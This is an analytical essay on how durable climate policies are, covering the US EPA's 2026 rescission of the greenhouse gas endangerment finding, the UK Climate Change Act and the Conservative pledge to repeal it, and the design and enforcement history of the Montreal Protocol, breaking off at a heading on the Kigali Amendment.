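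The finding for greenhouse gases began with a petition from 19 organisations in 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026). EPA refused the petition in 2003, arguing that the Clean Air Act did not cover climate change. Massachusetts and other states sued, and in 2007 the Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4 in *Massachusetts v. EPA*. The Court held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act, and that EPA could decline to regulate them only for reasons based on the statute.

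In December 2009 EPA found that six greenhouse gases together endanger health and welfare through effects such as heat, worse air quality, extreme weather and rising seas. It also found that American vehicles contribute to the problem. In 2005 they produced about 4% of global greenhouse gas emissions and 23% of US emissions.

According to the Congressional Research Service, only the vehicle standards depended directly on the finding, though people often describe it as the basis of all federal climate regulation. EPA's rules for power plants, oil and gas facilities and aircraft cite the finding as scientific support but have separate legal foundations.

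Administrations of both parties rewrote the vehicle standards, in 2020, 2021 and 2024, but left the finding in place. Opponents in Congress introduced resolutions against the finding and bills to remove greenhouse gases from the Act, but none became law.

### EPA's reasons for rescinding it

On his first day back in office in 2025, Trump ordered EPA to review the finding. The agency finalised the rescission on 12 February 2026 and published it on 18 February, and it took effect on 20 April. The agency also repealed every greenhouse gas standard for cars and trucks.

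EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) gives several grounds and treats each as sufficient alone:

- **The meaning of the statute.** EPA now reads "air pollution" in section 202(a) as pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure. It also concludes that the agency may not make a finding without considering the standards that would follow from it.
- **Major questions.** The Supreme Court has held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political importance. EPA sees no such permission here.
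- **Futility.** By EPA's estimate, eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would reduce warming by only 0.037°C by 2100, and sea level rise by 1.4 centimetres. EPA considers it unreasonable to impose huge costs for so little.

An argument about democracy underlies these grounds. EPA says that Congress should decide how to respond to climate change, and that it did not do so when it wrote a law about domestic air pollution decades ago. The administration also objects to rules that push buyers towards electric cars. EPA's *Final Rule* (2026) estimates the savings from the repeal at more than $1.3 trillion.

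That figure leaves out much of the cost. According to the Congressional Research Service, EPA's impact analysis subtracted costs such as extra fuel from the savings, and its estimates ranged from a net loss of $180 billion to a net gain of $920 billion. The analysis put no monetary value on harm to health or the climate. The agency expects the repeal to add 8.3 billion tonnes of emissions by 2055, about four and a half times what the American transport sector emitted in 2022.

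The futility argument is weak as a general principle. Almost any single source of greenhouse gases looks trivial beside the global total, so the same reasoning would justify leaving nearly all of them unregulated. In 2007 the Supreme Court rejected the idea that a step is worthless because it is small. Still, a voter could reasonably ask whether avoiding 0.037°C of warming is worth the cost, and EPA is right that Congress has never voted directly on that question.

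EPA had also proposed to dispute the climate science, relying on a report by five scientists the Department of Energy had recruited, but it dropped that argument. A federal court had found that the department broke the law on open advisory committees when it set up the group, and the National Academies of Sciences had published a long review supporting the original finding. Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, of Harvard Law School, suggest in *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) that EPA probably thought the scientific argument would be vulnerable in court.

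### Where the litigation stands

Seventeen health and environmental groups sued on the day of publication. Massachusetts sued in March, along with 24 other states and territories, the District of Columbia and 12 local governments. West Virginia, Kentucky and 23 other states asked to join on EPA's side. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, is hearing the cases together.

The court has not yet ruled on whether the rescission is lawful. On 5 October 2026 it refused a request from a group of young plaintiffs to suspend the rescission while the case continues, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026). It also refused other challengers' request to pause the case so that EPA could consider petitions to reopen its decision, and gave the parties 30 days to propose a format for written arguments. The database showed no further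 ruling by late November, so the rescission remains in force.

EPA had opposed the pause. It has an interest in a quick decision, because a new president might decline to defend the rescission if the case is still undecided in January 2029.

Many lawyers expect EPA to struggle under existing precedent. One of them writes for The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mainly by law professors. He once drafted a brief making EPA's main argument and still has sympathy for it, but in *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* (2026), he writes that the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2007 and rarely reconsiders its interpretation of a statute. If the Court was wrong, he says, it is up to Congress to fix the mistake.

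But none of the five justices in the 2007 majority is still on the Court. Nicholas Muller, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Bloomberg Government's *EPA Endangerment Rollback Primed for Lengthy Legal Road Ahead* that he would not be surprised if today's Court took a very different view.

### A reversal that could prevent reinstatement

EPA could have kept its power to regulate greenhouse gases and weakened the standards, or made a new finding that the danger was small. A later administration could have reversed either decision through the same procedure. By arguing that it never had the power, EPA is asking the courts for a ruling that would bind its successors.

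A change in administrative law could make the US repeal hard to reverse. Until 2024, judges generally accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable, so a new administration could often adopt a different one. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* the Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to find the single best reading themselves. Kranz and colleagues conclude that EPA framed its interpretation as the best reading to lock it in. If the Supreme Court agreed with EPA, no later administration could regulate greenhouse gases under section 202(a) unless Congress changed the law, and rules for other sectors would probably be at risk too.

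How much a later administration could do depends on the ground on which the case is decided:

| Final ruling | What a later administration could do |
| --- | --- |
| The rescission was unlawful | Keep the old finding, if the court restores it, and set new standards |
| EPA wrongly grouped the six gases, or vehicle emissions are too small to count | Try to make a new finding that avoids the problem |
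| Section 202(a) does not cover climate change | Ask Congress for a new law |

The middle row is based on what the legal scholar Daniel Farber told the journalist James Baratta in an interview for *The American Prospect*. Farber adds that Congress would be free to reinstate the finding.

Some supporters of the repeal worry that it is not yet permanent. The Washington Examiner's *How to save Trump EPA's 'biggest deregulatory move in history'* warns that the rescission alone changes policy but not the law, and that a Democratic president could restore the finding in 2029 if the 2007 precedent still stands.

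An ordinary repeal ends a policy without changing its chance of being restored, but this one is also meant to reduce that chance. A sympathetic president could restore the finding through EPA in a year or two. Restoring it through Congress would require both chambers and the president, and usually 60 of the 100 senators. Bills to write greenhouse gases into the Clean Air Act have failed, as have bills to exclude them. Because Congress is deadlocked, the side that loses in the Supreme Court may be unable to reverse the result for decades.

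The defenders of the finding benefited from the same kind of protection. *Massachusetts v. EPA* took an option away from later administrations, and opponents in Congress did not have the votes to overturn it. Both sides also have a democratic argument. EPA wants elected legislators to decide a question this large. The Court said in 2007 that legislators had already chosen broad language so that the Act would not become obsolete as science and circumstances changed. On that view, the broad wording made up for institutions' slowness to adapt, and a narrow reading would take that remedy away.

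The Congressional Review Act gives Congress a milder device of this kind. Simple majorities in both chambers can cancel a recent regulation if the president signs the measure, and the agency may not reissue the regulation in substantially the same form without a new law. Both parties have used the act on climate policy. In 2021 Democrats cancelled a Trump-era rollback of methane rules, and in 2025 Republicans cancelled the regulation that implemented a charge on methane emissions.

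Permanently ending EPA's authority over greenhouse gases could also expose industry to new risks. In 2011 the Supreme Court blocked a federal lawsuit against power companies over their emissions because the Clean Air Act already gave EPA authority over the matter. If the Act gives EPA no such authority, that defence weakens, and the argument that federal law overrides state climate laws may weaken too. Kranz and colleagues report that most of the industry had not asked for the rescission, and that many firms and trade groups told EPA they feared more lawsuits and state action. In February 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear an oil company's attempt to stop a suit in which Boulder County, Colorado, seeks damages for the effects of climate change.

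## The UK Climate Change Act

The UK's Climate Change Act became law in 2008 and has outlasted two changes of governing party. It is a framework law that sets a target and a procedure for reaching it but leaves the choice of policies to ministers. Both main parties supported it for almost seventeen years. In October 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal it. Repeal would take only an ordinary majority in Parliament.

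### How the Act works

Section 1 originally required the responsible minister to cut the UK's net greenhouse gas emissions to 80% below their 1990 level by 2050. In 2019 Theresa May's Conservative government raised the target to 100%, or "net zero", which means the country may emit no more than it removes from the air.

The rest of the Act tries to stop governments from leaving all the work to the 2040s. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2025) describes most of the steps:

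1. The Climate Change Committee, an independent group of experts, recommends a carbon budget, which is a cap on the country's total emissions over five years.
2. The government proposes a budget about twelve years before the period begins, and both Houses of Parliament vote on it. Ministers may depart from the Committee's figure, but they have to publish their reasons.
3. Ministers must prepare policies that will meet the budget and explain to Parliament how they will do so.
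4. The Committee reports on progress every year. The government has to reply, but it does not have to accept the recommendations.
5. If ministers neglect one of these duties, campaigners can ask the High Court to rule that they acted unlawfully.

A five-year cap allows for higher emissions in a cold winter. It also limits the running total of emissions, which matters more for warming than the level in any single year.

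The long lead time gives companies notice, but it also means that the ministers who set a budget will rarely have to meet it. The seventh budget, which Parliament approved in June 2026, covers 2038 to 2042. It allows emissions of 535 million tonnes, or 107 million a year, about a quarter of what the UK emitted in 2025. Later ministers may put the cuts off. To reduce this risk, the Act requires ministers to produce a plan early, while a court can still intervene if it is inadequate.

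### Two defeats in court

The High Court has twice ruled against such a plan. In October 2021 Boris Johnson's government published its plan for the sixth budget, which covers 2033 to 2037 and requires emissions 78% below their 1990 level. The court found the plan unlawful in July 2022 because the government had not published enough detail on how it would meet the target. Ministers published a revised plan in March 2023, which the court also found unlawful in May 2024. It gave the government a year to produce another plan, and later extended the deadline to October 2025 because of the 2024 general election.

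These rulings came roughly a decade before the budget period begins. For a slow-onset risk, this gives the Act an advantage over a law that courts can enforce only after a target is missed.

But the court ordered ministers only to write a better plan, not to cut emissions, and more than three years passed between the first ruling and the plan now in use. Labour published that plan in October 2025, and it projects slower emissions cuts in transport and buildings than the Conservative plan it replaced, according to the Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026). Judges can make a government explain how it expects to cut emissions, but they have not made it more ambitious.

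### What the Act leaves to ministers

Ministers can meet a carbon budget in any way they like, and they often ignore the Climate Change Committee's advice. Carbon Brief cites the Committee's advice on diets and airport expansion as examples. The Act also requires a programme for adapting to a warmer climate. In November 2026 MPs on the Energy Security and Net Zero Committee complained that the government had failed to act on clear advice about adaptation.

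A carbon budget also does not protect the money needed to meet it. CIBSE Journal's *MPs approve new target to cut carbon by 87% by 2042* reports that the prime minister, Keir Starmer, cut the energy department's capital spending in 2026 to pay for defence. The carbon budgets do not include Britain's Paris Agreement pledge to cut emissions by 68% by 2030, and the government's own plan falls short of that pledge. The Committee found credible plans for only 44% of the cuts the pledge still requires, and no plan for 17%.

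A government can also loosen a carbon budget through its accounting rules, by buying carbon credits from abroad or leaving some emissions out of the count. In June 2026 ministers asked MPs to tighten both rules, by limiting credits so that cuts at home would have to meet the fifth budget, and by counting international flights and shipping from the sixth budget onwards (Westminster Brief, 2026). A less committed government could try to loosen these rules without changing the 2050 target.

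### Emissions since 2008

UK emissions were 407 million tonnes in 2025, half their 1990 level, and most of the fall came after the Act. In *The Conservatives have traded conservation for a scorched earth policy*, the Liberal Democrat MP Pippa Heylings writes that emissions have fallen by almost 42% since 2008, which implies a fall of only about 14% in the previous eighteen years. She considers the fall since 2008 evidence that the Act works. The UK also met its first three carbon budgets, and the Committee expects it to meet the fourth comfortably.

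The before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the reduction in emissions the Act caused. Almost half of the reduction since 2008 came from electricity, as wind and solar farms replaced coal. The policies behind this change included subsidies for renewables, a carbon price on power stations and European rules on air pollution. Some of them would probably have existed without the Act. The financial crisis, which began the year the Act passed, also cut industrial output.

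Factory closures are the critics' best evidence. The Conservative Party's *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025) points out that the Act counts only emissions produced within the UK. If a British chemical works shuts and its customers import the same chemicals, the country moves closer to its target, but global emissions may rise. Part of the most recent fall in UK emissions fits this pattern. Industrial emissions fell by 5.4 million tonnes in 2025, while total UK emissions fell by about 7.5 million tonnes net. Carbon Brief's *CCC* (2026) attributes the industrial drop to the closure of the blast furnaces at the Port Talbot steelworks and to lower output from energy-intensive firms. Port Talbot is an ambiguous example, though, because its owner is building an electric furnace there with a £500 million government grant.

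Closures cannot explain the disappearance of coal power, which accounts for more of the fall in emissions. The Act probably deserves some credit for that, since it gave every government after 2008 a legal reason to keep cutting emissions. But it works by prompting other policies, so any precise figure for its share would be a guess.

### Why nobody tried to repeal it

The Act began outside government, as a bill drafted in 2005 by two Friends of the Earth campaigners. Backbenchers from the three main parties introduced it in Parliament, but Labour ministers resisted. David Cameron, the new Conservative leader, then took up the cause to show that his party had changed, and published his own draft. According to a former aide, the environment secretary, David Miliband, remarked that Labour could not be the only major party against the bill. The House of Commons passed the bill in October 2008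 with 465 votes in favour. Conservatives cast 131 of those votes, and five Conservatives voted against.

The Act's near-unanimous passage is best seen as a sign that it had no serious opponent at the time. The vote did not bind later Conservatives, most of whom had not been there for it. Jill Rutter of the Institute for Government, a think tank, told Carbon Brief that political consensus had been a defining feature of British climate policy. While that consensus lasted, the Act's other defences went untested.

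One of these was reputation. The Conservatives had used the Act to improve their image, so attacking it would have been embarrassing. This did not stop Kemi Badenoch, who became party leader in 2024 and had herself supported net zero as a minister. She went ahead with the repeal pledge even though May condemned it as a "retrograde step".

Investors are a stronger defence in theory, because they lose money if policy changes. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Energy security, jobs and investment boost through climate action* reports more than £90 billion of private investment announced in clean energy since July 2024. Michael Grubb, an energy economist at University College London, told the Science Media Centre that strikingly few UK businesses wanted to scrap the Act. Business opposition did not prevent the pledge to repeal it either. Owners of existing wind farms usually have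 long contracts that set the price of their electricity, and repealing the Act would not by itself cancel those contracts. Firms planning new wind farms have the most to lose, but they can invest in another country instead of fighting repeal.

Leaving the choice of policies to ministers probably helped the Act to last. Writing for Oxford's Smith School, the climate economist Sam Fankhauser says that individual policies were "chopped and changed" while the framework stayed stable. A minister who disliked an insulation scheme could end it without attacking the Act. And because the Act itself imposes no charge on anyone, its opponents had no equivalent of the carbon price that Tony Abbott campaigned against in Australia.

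The Act also attracted little attention. In 2021 the sixth carbon budget went through a small committee of MPs without a full Commons debate, although it committed the country to cutting emissions by more than three quarters. This fits Freitas-Groff's finding that policies last longer when people have stopped thinking about them.

The quiet was unlikely to continue. Closing coal plants changed little in most people's daily lives, but 93% of the UK's remaining emissions come from outside the electricity supply, and much of the next stage involves cars and boilers. The Commons Environmental Audit Committee warned in 2026 that the public's consent cannot be assumed where costs come early and fall unevenly and benefits come later, according to Business News Wales' *Fairness Must Drive Seventh Carbon Budget Plans, MPs Tell Government*.

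### The end of the agreement

On 2 October 2025 Badenoch announced that a Conservative government would repeal the Act, abolish the Climate Change Committee and replace them with a strategy for cheap energy. Reform UK, a right-wing populist party then leading the polls, had already promised to scrap the net zero target. The Independent's *Tories pledge to scrap landmark climate legislation in favour of ‘cheap’ energy* reports that Reform's leader, Nigel Farage, claims scrapping the target would save £30 billion a year. In their briefing, the Conservatives accuse Reform's deputy leader of having "made up a number" for the cost of net zero.

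The seventh carbon budget was the first real test of the new division. On 2 June 2026 the energy secretary, Ed Miliband (2026), proposed the level the Committee had recommended, about 87% below 1990 emissions. The House of Lords approved it on 23 June, but first voted by 61 to 60 for an amendment to express regret that the budget would raise energy prices and speed up deindustrialisation. The amendment had no legal effect. UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) lists one Conservative who voted against the amendment, Lord Deben, who had helped to introduce the original bill in 2005 and later chaired the Committee.

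The Commons approved the budget the next day by 332 votes to 94, according to Argus Media's *UK to set in law GHG cuts of 87pc over 1990-2042* (2026), and it became law that week. No Conservative or Reform MP voted for it. TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026), whose totals are slightly lower, records 85 Conservatives and six Reform MPs voting against. Labour's large majority made the result safe, so the vote reflected the government's strength more than the Act's.

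The Conservatives have since hardened their position. In July Badenoch said that nobody who still believed in net zero targets could stand for the party at the next election, and that she was vetting 2,000 possible candidates, according to Left Foot Forward's *Kemi Badenoch criticised for vowing to purge former Tory MPs* (2026). Excluding these candidates could matter more than the pledge. Party unity made repeal more likely in Ragusa and Birkhead's study of Congress, and a party that removes dissenters before an election is more likely to be united after it.

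Around the start of September 2026, a Conservative MP, Andrew Bowie, planned to ask the Commons to vote on abolishing both the Act and the Committee. The party dropped the plan the night before. Heylings wondered whether common sense had prevailed, but she also offered another explanation, that the procedure was meant for backbenchers and Bowie had just become shadow energy secretary. The motion had almost no chance of becoming law in a Parliament with a Labour majority. RPC's *The Week That Was* (2026) reports that the shadow chancellor repeated the promise to scrap the Act at the party's conference in October, so the withdrawal did not signal a change of policy.

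### The case for repeal and the replies

Critics mainly complain about cost. The Conservative briefing puts British industrial energy prices at 26.63p per kilowatt-hour in 2024, the highest in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It argues that legal targets push ministers into choices they would otherwise reject, such as burning American wood in a Yorkshire power station because the rules class it as clean. Lord Redwood (2026), in *My speech on the stupidity of the UK's carbon budget*, adds that renewables make the country pay twice, for the wind farm and for the gas plant that stands idle until the wind drops.

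Defenders of the Act mostly blame gas for high energy costs. George Smeeton's *Analysis*, written for a group that supports net zero, cites industry figures in which wholesale costs make up 40% of a typical household energy bill and policy costs 6.5%. The steel industry also says it pays more for electricity than its European rivals mainly because of wholesale prices and Britain's reliance on gas power. Manufacturing's share of the economy was also falling long before the Act passed in 2008, from 30.1% in 1970 to 12.8% in 2002.

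The 6.5% probably understates what climate policy costs, because the carbon price on gas power stations appears in the wholesale share of the bill and the cost of new lines to distant wind farms appears under network costs. Redwood is also right that a grid with a lot of wind power needs backup. How much that backup adds to the bill depends on the price of gas, which has jumped twice in five years, first after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and then with the war in Iran.

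The Committee estimates the net cost of reaching net zero at £116 billion over 25 years, about £70 per person per year. Its earlier estimates were several times higher. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's independent fiscal forecaster, has estimated that 3°C of global warming could shrink the economy by 8% by the early 2070s. Comparing these two numbers, as supporters often do, overstates the Act's benefit, because Britain produces about 1% of global emissions and can't avoid that damage unless other countries cut their emissions too.

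Badenoch thinks other countries are not following Britain. Carbon Brief replies that 69 countries now have framework climate laws, up from four in 2008, and that New Zealand, Canada and Nigeria explicitly based theirs on the British one. It adds that countries that each produce 1% or less of global emissions together produce about a third of the total. This answers the claim that small emitters don't matter, but not the worry that Britain may pay while others hold back.

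The second complaint is that the Act is undemocratic. The Conservatives say it puts energy policy in the hands of an unelected committee that is not accountable for energy prices. This is legally wrong, because the Committee only advises and ministers decide. Cameron had wanted an independent body with the power to adjust the targets, but Labour refused. Still, the Committee has more influence than its legal role suggests. The government adopted its exact figure for the seventh budget, and a minister who wanted a weaker one would have had to defend that choice in public and possibly in court.

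MPs also had to vote on the seventh budget before seeing a full plan for meeting it, though Miliband offered an assessment of costs and benefits beforehand. He agreed to a debate in the full Commons, as the Environmental Audit Committee had asked. Rishi Sunak, as prime minister, had argued in 2023 that Parliament should consider budget and plan together. The critics seem to be right about this, because it is hard to consent to a target without knowing what it will involve.

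Their argument about the courts is weaker. The Conservative briefing names three projects that opponents used the Act to challenge: the HS2 railway, a third runway at Heathrow and a national roads programme. All three challenges eventually failed, though they may have caused delay and expense.

The seventh budget constrains governments elected in the late 2030s, but the general objection to binding future majorities has less force here because those governments can change the law.

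### What repeal would take

The British Parliament cannot bind its successors, so the Act has no more legal protection than an ordinary law. Without a new act, ministers can weaken the 2050 target only for limited reasons, such as new scientific evidence, and only with Parliament's approval. But a government with a majority in the Commons can pass a bill to repeal the Act and abolish the Committee, much as other parliaments have abolished guardians of future generations. The House of Lords can usually delay a bill by about a year, and by convention it does not block one that the winning party promised in its manifesto. In Tsebelis's terms, a British government with a disciplined majority faces hardly any other veto players.

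International law is also an obstacle to repeal, but a weak one. The barrister Estelle Dehon told Carbon Brief that repeal without a similar replacement would breach the UK's obligations under the climate treaties and human rights law. Britain's trade agreement with the European Union also contains rules against weakening climate protection. The Conservatives say they would stay in the Paris Agreement, which they argue does not require binding targets in domestic law. A breach could bring lawsuits and trade disputes, but British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for conflicting with a treaty.

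The risk of repeal therefore depends almost entirely on who wins elections. The next general election is due by August 2029. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance of a government committed to repeal, and an 80% chance that such a government would carry it through. The chance of repeal in the next parliament would then be 40%. In 2015, the legal safeguards against repeal were no stronger, but the same calculation would have given almost zero because no party with a realistic chance of governing wanted to repeal the Act.

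A later Parliament could restore the Act by the same ordinary majority, so repeal would be less final than the ruling the EPA is seeking in the United States. Restoring the cross-party agreement would be harder. In 2006 Labour agreed to a climate bill because it feared being the only major party without one. A government that restored the Act would probably face at least one large party promising to repeal it again, and investors would have to allow for that.

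## The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty under which governments have stopped nearly all production of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Almost every member country has changed governments since it joined, and none has withdrawn. A government that turns against the Protocol can withdraw only its own country, on a year's notice, whereas a single hostile majority in Parliament could repeal the UK's Climate Change Act.

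### Why the harm is delayed

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and damages crops. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were widely used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason, almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Over several years they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. Each atom turns ozone into ordinary oxygen and comes out unchanged, so it can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted this in 1974, eleven years before British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica.

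CFC-11, once the standard gas for making foam, has an atmospheric lifetime of about 50 years. If all emissions stopped today, about 55% of it would remain after thirty years. The actual decline is slower because old foam and refrigerators keep leaking. Ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen only about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's World Meteorological Organization. The benefit for skin cancer rates is delayed further, because these cancers often appear decades after exposure to ultraviolet light.

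### A modest first cut, and a way to tighten it

The 1987 treaty required industrialised members to halve their use of five CFCs from 1986 levels by the end of the 1990s, and to freeze their use of halons, a related group of firefighting chemicals. These limits were too weak to save the ozone layer, because chlorine would have kept building up.

But the drafters used a supermajority rule, which usually protects the status quo, to make the planned cut hard to stop. Under the original text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, the 50% limit would apply unless two thirds of the members voting, representing at least two thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. Countries with just over a third of consumption could therefore keep the limit in place.

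The treaty also has an unusual procedure, called adjustment, for tightening controls on chemicals it already lists:

1. The treaty's secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before the members meet.
2. The members try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds vote is enough. Since an amendment agreed in London in 1990, that vote must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
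3. The decision binds every member, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the members receive formal notice.

Under most treaties, each stricter target needs a new round of ratification, which any national legislature can refuse. The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure avoids this by letting members tighten limits with a two-thirds vote. Loosening a limit would presumably take the same vote, so a few unwilling governments can neither block a stricter limit nor force a weaker one. In practice, members have always made adjustments by consensus.

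The parties have used the adjustment procedure often. In June 1990 they replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, which became binding the following March. In 1992 they brought the date for industrialised countries forward to 1996. Some adjustments were small, such as the 1995 change to the cap on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which are CFC substitutes that do less damage to ozone. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records that the parties tightened this cap by replacing "three point one" with "two point eight". This series of changes is close to the gradual approach that Levin and colleagues recommend.

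The adjustment procedure can bind a government to a rule that it opposed and its legislature never debated. The objection that this is undemocratic is fairly weak, because each country accepted the procedure when it joined and can leave. Adding a new group of chemicals is a bigger step and requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

### Trade limits, money, experts and compliance

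The treaty bars members from trading the controlled chemicals, and many products containing them, with non-members. This was meant to keep countries from staying out so they could sell cheap CFCs to everyone else. Each new member left non-members with fewer countries to trade these goods with, which made staying out less attractive. The ban would have put much less pressure on them without the United States and Europe, the largest markets.

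Developing countries had used few CFCs and saw no reason to pay for a problem that rich countries had caused. The treaty gave them ten extra years to comply, but China and India refused to join without financial help. They joined after the members set up the Multilateral Fund in 1990, through which richer countries pay the agreed extra costs of compliance, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory.

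Panels of experts assess the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years. The technology panel includes engineers from industry, who can tell negotiators whether a substitute works. The 1990 adjustments, reprinted in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), cite these assessments as their basis. The assessments also help keep the rules from becoming outdated by giving members a regular occasion to revise them.

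A country that misses a target goes before a committee of ten member countries, which usually agrees a recovery plan with it and helps it find money. Sanctions, such as losing the right to trade as a member, are a last resort. In 1995, for example, Russia warned that it would miss the phase-out deadline. Other members restricted its exports while donors paid to close its plants, and production ended in 2000. A harsher system might have encouraged Russia to hide the problem or leave.

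### How CFC makers came to gain from the ban

In 1980, American firms that made or used CFCs formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose further controls. The largest producer, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply. It had been looking for substitutes but largely stopped around 1981, when new regulation seemed unlikely and the substitutes would have cost more than CFCs.

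The Alliance and DuPont accepted the idea of international limits in 1986. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and American producers feared that further national rules would restrict them but not their European rivals, whereas a treaty would bind them all. In March 1988, after a scientific panel reported ozone losses well beyond Antarctica, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs.

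The ban also gave producers a chance to earn more. CFCs were a commodity with thin profit margins, whereas the substitutes were new, patented and more expensive. Few customers would have paid extra for them while CFCs were on sale. Once a firm had built a plant to make the substitutes, the return of CFCs would have cost it money.

In 1995 two Republican congressmen, Tom DeLay and John Doolittle, introduced bills to repeal or delay the American phase-out. Neither passed. By then, few large firms stood to gain from bringing CFCs back.

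Many manufacturers switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the treaty's members agreed to phase these down too, which again gave firms with newer refrigerants to sell a reason to support the limits. The old lobby group, now called the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, opposes the Trump administration's 2026 delay to HFC rules. Its director complains that the delay rewards foreign firms that did not invest in alternatives (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA’s HFC delay tests Trump’s made in America agenda*). The delay hurt firms such as HillPhoenix, which had tripled the workforce at a Georgia factory to build refrigeration equipment that uses carbon dioxide instead of HFCs.

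Producers tend to back a ban when their next product is ready, so controls that depend on their support may arrive late. The substitutes they prefer may also cause new problems, as HFCs did.

### Was the problem just easy?

CFCs were harder to replace than sceptics often say. In 1987 there was no proven substitute for several major uses, including car air conditioning. Other uses were easy to replace, and electronics makers found that they could clean circuit boards with water or avoid the cleaning altogether. The economist Eugenie Dugoua compared research on CFC substitutes with research on similar molecules unrelated to ozone, and estimated that the treaty raised the number of patents on the substitutes by about 400%. This fits DuPont's decision to stop its own search for substitutes when regulation looked unlikely. Durwood Zaelke, who heads an environmental institute, also argues in Mint's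 *Kigali Amendment at 10* that binding schedules gave manufacturers a reason to invest. The treaty therefore helped make substitutes cheap, although a schedule can't produce a substitute that is chemically impossible.

The small number of producers probably mattered a great deal. A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments could count the output and negotiate with those companies. By contrast, carbon dioxide comes from billions of engines, boilers and fires, and its largest producers have no single product to sell in place of coal and oil.

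People often overestimate how much visible evidence contributed to the original agreement. Satellite images of the ozone hole alarmed the public, but in September 1987 scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused it, and the negotiators deliberately left it out of their case. Scientists proved the link over the next six months, so the proof helps explain why the members tightened the treaty so quickly more than why they first agreed to it.

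A fourth explanation, which may be the strongest, is that the United States stood to gain far more from controls than they would cost. The EPA estimated at the time that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion up to 2075, and that the benefits would exceed $1 trillion even if no other country acted, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer. A government that expects such a return needs little further incentive from a treaty. The treaty's design mattered more for countries with less to gain, and for keeping them in once the costs rose.

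### The CFC-11 breach

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and colleagues reported that someone was probably making CFC-11 again. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, so its concentration in the air should have been falling faster and faster. Instead the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. Annual global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, more than leaks from old foam could easily explain.

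Measurements at remote sites showed that emissions had risen but could not show exactly where. Another team, led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol, used monitoring stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, which lie downwind of China. When CFC-11 levels briefly spiked, they used weather models to work out where the air had come from. In 2019 they reported that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Campaigners and *New York Times* reporters had already found Chinese foam makers who said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

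China inspected foam factories, shut down illegal production and tightened its monitoring. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, roughly their level before the breach. Emissions from eastern China also returned to their earlier level. The later studies concluded that the damage to the ozone layer would probably be small if the improvement lasted.

Small workshops caused the breach by ignoring a law that was still in force, which required no political victory. The treaty's members corrected the breach, but only after about five years of illegal production. They were also lucky that the violators were upwind of two suitable monitoring stations. The source of about half the global increase remains uncertain. Much of Africa, South America and South Asia is still poorly monitored, and in November 2026 the members failed to agree on arrangements for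 new stations.

### Recovery and the remaining gaps

The 2022 scientific assessment projected that, under current policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full version of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of this year. In November, NASA and NOAA scientists estimated that the ozone hole would recover in the 2070s.

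The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, a year after one of the smallest in decades. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) attributes its size to unusual weather in the stratosphere. If chlorine levels had been the same as in 2000, the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger. Opponents of a slow-acting policy could easily present one bad year as proof that it has failed.

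An old exemption is also delaying the recovery. The treaty does not limit ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstocks (ingredients for other products). Its drafters assumed that only 0.5% would escape and that this use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that emissions are much higher than that. Feedstock use has more than doubled, and Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports the team's estimate that the leaks could delay recovery by about seven years. The treaty's members postponed a decision on feedstocks in 2025, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). The chemical industry has something to lose from tighter rules on feedstocks.

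### The Kigali Amendment and the American delay

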